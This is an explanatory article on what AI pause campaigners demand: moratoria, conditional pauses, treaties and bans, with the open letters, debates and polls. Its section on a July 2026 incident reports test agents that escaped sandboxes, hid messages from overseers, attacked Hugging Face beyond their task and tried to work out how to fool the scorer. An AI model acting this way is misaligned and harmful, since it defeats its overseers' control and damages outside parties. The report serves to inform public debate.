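# What AI pause activists demand: moratorium, conditional pause, treaty or permanent ban

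## What a demand to pause AI consists of

Since early 2023, campaign groups, research institutes and many scientists have called for a halt to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These groups and scientists want different things, though news reports tend to call all of their demands a "pause". Some ask for a moratorium, a halt that lasts for a stated time or until a stated event. Others want a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to build a model, or a promise from each company to stop if its rivals stop. A few want a permanent ban, which no later event would lift.

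### The basic terms

Most pause proposals would forbid large training runs or require a license for them. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. In it, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because that boundary moves with every new release, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for parameters or computing power. This definition works for a survey of risks, but it is harder to use in a law or treaty, because a company has to know before it starts a training run whether the run is legal. Many campaigners therefore look for a numerical threshold.

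The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cluster of 100,000 of them has a top speed of about 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their top speed, and at 40% of it the same run takes about a month. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the amount of hardware that matches the speed of one H100.

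A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a training run, seek approval for it or refrain from it. A threshold above which runs are forbidden is called a cap. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relayed by Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

Two further terms describe systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary between groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal from 2025, sets a higher bar and concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive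 tasks. A system that beat everyone at science and programming but remained poor at some other kinds of thinking might meet the first definition of superintelligence but not the second.

### Five questions for every proposal

A slogan can hide most of what a proposal would do. On October 20, 2026, activists across the United States held a walkout under the words "Freeze AI Now", which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* had advertised with a long list of partner groups. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the protest as a call for a freeze on rapid AI development and for more thoughtful regulation by Congress. Someone who agreed with every word of that could still favour a six-month moratorium or a permanent ban. Five questions separate the proposals:

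1. What would stop?
2. Who must stop?
3. What starts the halt?
4. What ends it?
5. How would anyone check compliance?

Most groups that demand a pause want to stop training runs for large general-purpose models and would leave existing products alone. PauseAI (2024), for example, exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A pause could also cover the release of finished models, the publication of more efficient training methods, or the production of faster chips. A ban on release alone would not stop a company from training a powerful model and using it internally for months.

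A demand to pause AI may apply to one company, all the leading companies, one country or every country. A pause among fewer parties is easier to arrange but leaves more rivals free to carry on. PauseAI wants the United States to act at once, but it also seeks a global treaty because it doubts that any country or company will hold back for long while others continue.

Some authors want the halt to begin immediately. Others specify a condition that would trigger it, such as a failed safety test. This approach lets development continue until then, and it depends on tests that reveal the danger early enough for a halt to help.

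A demand for a halt may specify an end date, a condition for lifting it, or no end. A lifting condition is what developers or governments must show before work resumes, such as proof of safety or public consent, and somebody must judge whether they have shown it. If the condition can never be met, the halt is permanent. PauseAI openly accepts this, saying that controlling such systems may prove impossible and that nobody should train them in that case. A halt that ends also carries a risk that critics call overhang, in which unused chips and methods accumulate during the halt and could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

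Verification is how each party checks whether the others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors might visit data centres, regulators might track chips, and employees might report violations. Without verification, each party has to trust competitors who gain by cheating.

### Three meanings of "conditional pause"

Campaigners and their critics both use the phrase "conditional pause", and they attach the condition to different parts of the plan.

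- A condition that starts the halt: companies may keep training until a model fails an agreed safety test, and then all of them must stop.
- A condition that ends the halt: companies stop now and resume once they can show that their systems are safe.
- A condition that others join: a company stops if all of its main rivals credibly stop too.

Starting and lifting conditions differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under a starting condition, development continues unless someone demonstrates danger, whereas under a lifting condition it stays halted until developers demonstrate safety. Lowry uses a lifting condition when inviting people to the launch of a local PauseAI branch, describing a pause on the most powerful systems until someone can show them to be safe and under meaningful control.

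In a reciprocal pause, each party stops only if the others do, and no finding about safety is needed. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to experts, no single company can credibly slow down on its own because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies' labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A reciprocal pause without a lifting condition does not specify when the companies may resume, so a complete proposal may well combine two or three of these conditions.

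### Who makes the demands

Seven organisations wrote or promoted most of the proposals.

- The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month moratorium, and the superintelligence statement of 2025.
- PauseAI, which Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes as an international group established in 2023, seeks a global pause until developers can build advanced systems safely. Its British branch is PauseAI UK.
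- Stop AI, an American protest group, demands a permanent ban.
- Stop the AI Race, a campaign active in San Francisco, presses AI companies to commit to a reciprocal pause.
- The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues for a treaty with a starting condition.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, proposes an international agreement with a cap on training compute.
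- ControlAI, a campaign group in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence.

### The worry they share

All seven fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. PauseAI argues that companies are trying to build systems that surpass humans in every domain, including building more powerful AI. It says the companies' own researchers admit they do not know how to keep such systems under human control, and concludes that a mistake could end in human extinction. Campaigners add that a halt has to come before such a system exists, since people might be unable to impose one afterwards.

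Official definitions of loss of control are less dramatic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from this year's international safety report, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the paper, this need not mean extinction and could also mean a lasting future in which people have little say. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a lower bar. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so even a temporary loss could qualify.

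Worry about losing control of AI is the reason most of the proposals target the strongest general-purpose models and leave other uses alone. The Future of Life Institute also lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security as concerns, and some protesters care most about jobs or art.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

For years this argument rested mainly on theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by operating a computer.

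OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data that served as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. But they could install software through a shared internal package store called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first misuse of this store to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note there asking others for a missing file. By May 26, an agent had used the store to reach the internet. On July 4, heavy agent traffic brought the store down. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt it, but those in charge of the response did not know what the agents had been using it for.

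On July 8 the agents set up a new message board by hiding text in the names of directories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys on the internet on July 10. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and on July 12 they spread across several server clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later.

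OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions online. Both agree that the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

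Under the European definition, the incident arguably amounts to loss of control for some days. Under the international report's definition it does not, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. Neither account shows an agent seeking power for its own sake, and OpenAI maintains in its August technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. However, some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but attacked it anyway, and the isolation failed repeatedly over two months. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on release would not cover a model like it.

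METR's findings have limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

After the incident, OpenAI and state legislators adopted the language of danger. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed" so that safeguards could keep up. The lead sponsors of state AI safety laws used the same phrase on September 3 in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Public support for the campaigners rose later, only partly because of the break-in. In mid-September, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of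 people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days, and linked the surge to stories about rogue agents and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The group's director, Joseph Miller, singled out a public warning by the researcher Jacob Coxon. Street protests did not always draw large crowds. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen protesters that same week.

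### The London march of November 2026

On November 21, 2026, hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's offices in central London to Downing Street in a protest organised by PauseAI UK. A News described the march as a call for tighter regulation (*London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026), but the organisers want a halt to frontier development. One placard read "Just don't build AGI", which, taken literally, is a call for a permanent ban.

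The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak published interviews with three marchers. Chris, 33, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the larger systems until people can do it safely. He specified what would stop, when it would stop and what would end the moratorium. Alastair, 60, wanted a pause now, with international regulation and collaboration, which partly specifies who must stop. Josh, 24, spoke of the risk of extinction but is not quoted proposing a particular remedy. None of the three is quoted explaining how anyone would check that training had stopped.

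The November marchers took their demand to the government. At an earlier march, on February 28, more than 300 people had walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) described such support as a first step towards binding international regulation.

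## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute organised the two open letters that brought the idea of an AI pause to a wide public. In March 2023 it asked companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public supported lifting it.

### The six-month pause of March 2023

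The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in the month the letter was published. The pause was to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

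The labs were supposed to spend the six months writing a shared set of safety protocols with outside experts, and independent auditors would then check that the labs followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would work on creating new AI regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, watermarking synthetic content, setting liability for harm and publicly funding safety research.

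The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months and did not explicitly say what would end it. They did write that labs should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Applied strictly, that principle could have extended the pause for years, but nobody had the job of deciding when the labs had met it.

"More powerful than GPT-4" was also hard to define. Two days after the letter made the news, the organisers responded in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some compute threshold. They did not propose a number. OpenAI had kept secret how much computation GPT-4's training used, so rival labs could only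 have guessed whether a planned run would use more.

The same document contains replies to several other objections:

- Six months is too short. The organisers agreed that the wider reforms would take longer. They hoped that a pause would let racing companies coordinate and would build political will.
- Other countries would catch up. They answered that six months is not long enough for that, and that nobody wins by launching a model that may be uncontrollable.
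- The letter feeds hype about AI. They accepted that they might be wrong about how near AGI is, but argued that models were becoming more powerful either way and that malicious users could already exploit them.
- Nobody has done this before. They pointed to the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975.

The first two replies are hard to reconcile, because a halt too brief for any rival to catch up may also be too brief to produce protocols that make a system safe beyond reasonable doubt. Asilomar is a real precedent, but it involved a fairly small community of scientists, mostly at universities, while the AI labs of 2023 were competing for customers and investors.

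### Who signed, and what the labs did

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who headed smaller AI companies, also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the labs the pause mainly concerned, did not sign. The text leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added false names to the list. The Future of Life Institute now shows 31,810 signatures.

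None of the leading labs announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk went on to found his own AI lab, xAI, as AFP reports in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The Future of Life Institute had suspected that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and it expected a public commitment by all of them to relieve that pressure. That may be right, but the letter gave no lab a reason to go first. The fallback of government action was also weak, because the signatories set no date after which governments should act and named no particular government.

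The letter also hurt people who shared its concerns, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he recalls that he declined to sign the "deeply flawed" text but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He thinks it also weakened the effect of a better text from May 2023, a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed that statement, which did not commit them to any particular action.

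### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME, on the day the letter appeared in the news, that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed. But he expected that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like current conditions, would kill everyone on Earth.

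He had two reasons for moving from that belief to a longer halt. First, more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. Researchers would also have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because no one would survive a failure to learn from it. Second, nobody can calculate in advance which capabilities will appear when, so a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. This counts against waiting for a failed test before pausing, as well as against a six-month limit.

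He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute. They would lower the ceiling over the years, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. He was willing to have states enforce these measures by force if necessary. He considered one exemption, for systems trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

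Yudkowsky's proposed halt is not quite a permanent ban, because he thought people could in principle build such an AI and survive, given far more preparation. He gave no test for when the halt could end. He said he would have backed a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium, but that no such plan existed. Two days later he added that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

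His conclusion depends heavily on his near-certainty about extinction. A reader who puts the danger at a few percent could accept both steps of his argument and still think a worldwide shutdown would give up too much. The point about time is harder to dispute, since even the Institute conceded that most of what it wanted would take longer than six months.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Institute launched its second text on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its demand, a single sentence of 30 words, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in".

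The signatories were unusually varied. The Institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatories also included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, five Nobel laureates, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Associated Press, in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, saw the inclusion of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Donald Trump's movement while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

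Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not sign, and neither did anyone notable from their companies, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*.

About 800 public figures had signed the Statement at its launch. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported more than 50,000 signatures. Two of the organisers' own pages now give different totals. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, while a copy of the Statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The lower number is probably an older count. By the higher count, the Statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter.

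### Who would judge the two conditions

The Statement does not specify who decides whether either condition has been met. "Broad scientific consensus" might mean a vote of an academy, a report by an international panel or a survey of researchers, and these could give different answers. It also matters which scientists count, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build them. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president and a professor at MIT, wants independent experts with no financial stake to decide, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on medicines. He proposed this in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Such an agency could give a clear answer, but the judgement of one panel in one country would be less than a broad consensus.

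Public buy-in is even vaguer. It could require an election, a law, a referendum or a favorable opinion poll, in one country or in all of them. The Institute relies on polls, and Hardin cites one as evidence that superintelligence currently "sorely lacks" public support. Neither the Statement nor the press release gives a percentage that would be enough.

A commenter under Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. The wording is a little milder than the commenter suggested, because the signatories asked for agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely, not for proof. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk, though other signatories might want more.

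### Pause or ban

News reports called the Statement a ban, and Tegmark said in the press release that experts want to ban a race to superintelligence. Russell, who signed it, said in the same release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Statement calls for a prohibition now and sets two conditions for ending it, so it is most accurately described as a moratorium with a lifting condition. It would become a permanent ban if the conditions proved impossible to meet.

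Russell is right that the proposed prohibition on superintelligence is an odd moratorium, because it would stop something no one has yet built. Mowshowitz points out that its loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. Its effect depends on how early it applies, since a prohibition on only the finished system may come too late to help, while one on every step that might lead there could block the next generation of ordinary models.

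The Institute's definitions make that line harder to draw. The Statement's preamble sets a higher bar, "essentially all" cognitive tasks, than Hardin does in the press release, where he writes "most". A company could therefore be in breach under the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

### Dean Ball's objections and Tegmark's reply

Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became a persistent critic of the Statement. In the debate with Tegmark that Shapira hosted in November 2025, he called the whole idea "nebulous". A ban has to be a law that defines what it forbids. Ball expects that by about 2030 some system will have solved the major open problems in mathematics and will write code and reason about law better than any person, without threatening anyone. He argued that a ban based on most workable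 definitions of superintelligence would forbid that system too.

Ball also objected to the first condition for lifting the prohibition. He argued that scientists cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one and test them in a controlled setting. Under a prohibition, only an officially approved group could do so, which would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball considers such a monopoly dangerous in itself. He also doubted that governments would reach the international agreement that a ban requires.

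Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Legislators would instead list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system does not cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown can be expected less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building.

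Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, not a ban. He added that aircraft regulators check many specific things, such as the materials in a turbine blade, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. He could not think of an equivalent list for a system that does almost everything. He also feared that established industries would use such a regulator to block useful technology, for example by demanding that no model cause job losses. He would rather rely on lawsuits, standards that grow out of experience, and controls at physical choke points such as the companies that make DNA to order. But he conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose damages exceed what the company responsible could pay.

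Tegmark wins the argument about vagueness, but only by changing the demand. The Statement would ban an activity until two conditions hold for the whole field, whereas a licensing regime would let each company go ahead once its own product passes. The medicine comparison is also weak because drug companies make a drug before they test it, and the fear about superintelligence is that building it could itself be dangerous. The reactor comparison fits better because approval comes before construction.

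Tegmark and Ball's underlying disagreement is about whether society will get to learn from the first serious failure. Tegmark thinks trial and error worked for cars but cannot work for something he considers more dangerous than hydrogen bombs. Ball does not rule out such dangers but thinks they are less likely, and he expects standards to develop gradually over a decade or more. Someone who shares Ball's estimate has little reason to accept the Statement's drawbacks, whereas Tegmark's estimate leaves little reason to wait for experience.

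A second argument, mostly on social media, was about whether a text this short is worth signing. Ball complained that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can legitimately declare a goal first, so that everyone learns how many share it, and work out the plan afterwards. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which reformers wanted to ban before anyone had settled the definition of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police. He also said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said "never", which surprised the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Ball objected to the promise to resume after safety was established, because he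 could not see how safety research would go on in the meantime.

### What changed between the two letters

The table applies the five questions to both letters and to Yudkowsky's demand.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, under a compute cap that falls over time | Development of superintelligence |
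| Who must stop? | All AI labs | Every country, including militaries | Everyone, by implication |
| What starts the halt? | Nothing further; it begins at once | Nothing further; it begins at once | Nothing further, but it has no effect until a project comes close |
| What ends it? | Six months or more | No date or test | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| How would anyone check? | "Verifiable", with no method | Tracking of all AI chips sold | Not addressed |

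The 2023 letter sought to pause work on the next generation of models, while the 2025 statement opposes a future kind of system, superintelligence. The pause would have interrupted work that companies were doing or planning in 2023, and a lab's refusal would have been visible. Superintelligence is much easier to oppose, which may be one reason why a papal adviser, a retired admiral or a film actor could sign without taking a view on GPT-4. The 2025 statement also replaced the fixed period with conditions, which removed the objection that six months is arbitrary but raised the question of who decides whether the conditions are met. The 2023 letter was addressed to labs, which can agree to pause. Only governments can impose a prohibition, so the 2025 statement is in effect a request to legislators, even though it does not mention them.

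Some legislators have responded. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, cites the Statement, a British bill of September 8, 2026, and legislation announced in the United States by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as signs of growing momentum for a ban. The Institute has kept the two conditions, which appear again in its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). But it has also gone back to making immediate demands on companies. On September 28, 2026, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), asked for limits on the labs' existing use of AI to build better AI.

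### What the public wants

Since public buy-in is one of the two lifting conditions, the polls matter more to the Statement than to most campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The respondents first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". The main results were:

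- 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".
- 64%, on a separate question, wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

The first 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under conditions with people who would never accept it. Hardin leaves out the "never" group when he repeats the figure. Tegmark arrived at his claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence by subtracting the 5%, but the remainder includes people who are undecided or content with regulated development. The poll shows that very few Americans like the present pace, but it does not show that 95% want a prohibition.

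Other pollsters have asked about a pause since 2023, and the share in favour has ranged from less than a third to more than two thirds. PauseAI cites support of 64% to 69%. The higher figure matches a YouGov survey soon after the first letter, in which 69% of 20,810 American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In its question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause and were concerned about "profound risks to society and humanity".

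Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral version of the question in 2023, saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It found that 51% supported a pause, while 70% wanted a regulator for AI like the FDA. Rethink Priorities suggests that its wording may explain the lower figure for a pause. That is plausible but not certain, because another YouGov poll included the opposing case in one version of its question and still found 60% in favour.

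The answer options seem to matter more than the introduction. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in late September 2026 about the development of powerful AI, only 30% chose a pause until someone can assess its safety, 47% chose to slow down for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month, which also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

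These results are compatible, because a yes-or-no question measures how many people would accept a pause, while a scale measures how many would choose it first. Many people who say yes to a pause apparently want slower development, and choose that when a pollster offers it. Campaigners can fairly claim that most Americans would tolerate a pause, but not that most prefer it to slower, better-regulated development. A permanent ban has even less support. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed 28 surveys and concluded that most people support a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI, and that fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue.

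Concern has grown since then, though unevenly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About three quarters of Democrats say it is too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, who are more likely to care about competing with countries like China. About eight in ten adults consider it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers.

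## PauseAI's global pause until safety is shown

Like the pause letter of 2023, PauseAI's proposal would stop the training of large models immediately. Like the Statement of 2025, it sets no end date and would lift the pause only once people know how to build the systems safely and have them under democratic control. PauseAI also describes the treaty and the international agency that would run the pause, which neither open letter did.

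### Which version is current

PauseAI has revised its proposal at least twice, and copies of the older versions still circulate. On October 9, 2024, it called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In the version of February 4, 2025, it called for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". In a third version, dated April 2026 and quoted in a research database, PauseAI names the proposed agency and gives countries a new veto power. The GPT-4 wording is out of date, because PauseAI still used the February 2025 wording to summarise its proposal in a 2026 list of its pages.

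The new wording no longer used GPT-4 as the benchmark. By 2025 several companies had released stronger models, so a pause at GPT-4's level sounded like a demand to go backwards. The old wording also tied an international rule to one company's product, whose size OpenAI had never published. In 2024 PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. In 2025 it kept both numbers and replaced the third test with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Developers can estimate and check an exam score, but they could keep disputing whether a model exceeds GPT-4.

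But PauseAI kept roughly the same limit when it stopped naming GPT-4. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for that model in 2023. The numbers that define "the most powerful general AI systems" are fixed, so the category does not change as AI systems improve.

### National pauses and the treaty

PauseAI wants individual countries to pause now, and singles out the United States, particularly California, because nearly all the leading companies are there. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, argued in 2023 that the United States and Britain could each pause at very short notice. But PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says it does not expect any single company or country to pause, because the rewards for carrying on are too large. Its plan therefore depends on a treaty rather than on national pauses.

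In 2024 PauseAI wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign that treaty, so any one government could have blocked it by refusing. The 2025 version drops this requirement. PauseAI now wants a new, faster way of making treaties that involves both the United States and China and gives no single country a veto. It still wants "buy-in from all countries" but does not explain how negotiators could get this quickly.

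PauseAI cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Both show that states can agree to give up a technology. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and few armies relied on blinding lasers, whereas PauseAI stresses how much money and power advanced AI could bring. PauseAI's *FAQ* argues that China's government has even more reason than others to fear uncontrollable AI, and should want a treaty that reliably stops everyone else too.

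The German branch has made the demand in two forms. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law. Governments would lift the ban only under the two conditions in the Statement of 2025. Nine months later, PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) called for a pause on the most capable systems until safety and democratic control can be assured. The two demands are closer in practice than they look, because the register entry also includes technical thresholds and approval of training runs. In November the branch also proposed a more modest first step: Germany would open negotiations together with other EU members and partners such as Britain.

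### The agency and its approvals

PauseAI models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The new body, called the International AI Safety Agency in the 2026 version of the proposal, would approve training runs and deployments and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. It would have more power than the IAEA, which inspects reactors but leaves licensing to national authorities. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also proposed an international supervisory authority for AI on the IAEA model in September 2026, though supervision need not involve a pause.

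Developers would need the agency's approval for any new training run above a certain size, and PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example. They could train models above any of the three thresholds only if the models' safety "can be guaranteed". The size that requires approval is far below those thresholds. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and individual researchers can now train models of that size. PauseAI does not say what the agency should look for in such small runs. It does want oversight during training, and it lists ways to detect secret runs, including chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers.

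Before a company could deploy a model, independent experts would have to test it and find no dangerous capabilities. The tests would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The rule would block many useful models if read strictly, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding the flaws that attackers exploit. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change. It also warns regulators not to rely on such tests alone, which is sensible because testers can miss a capability.

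The 2026 version adds a political check that would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and object to its instructions or to the values its developers had given it. This is the closest PauseAI comes to spelling out democratic control. The quoted clause does not specify how large the coalition must be, and the coalition may include many unelected governments.

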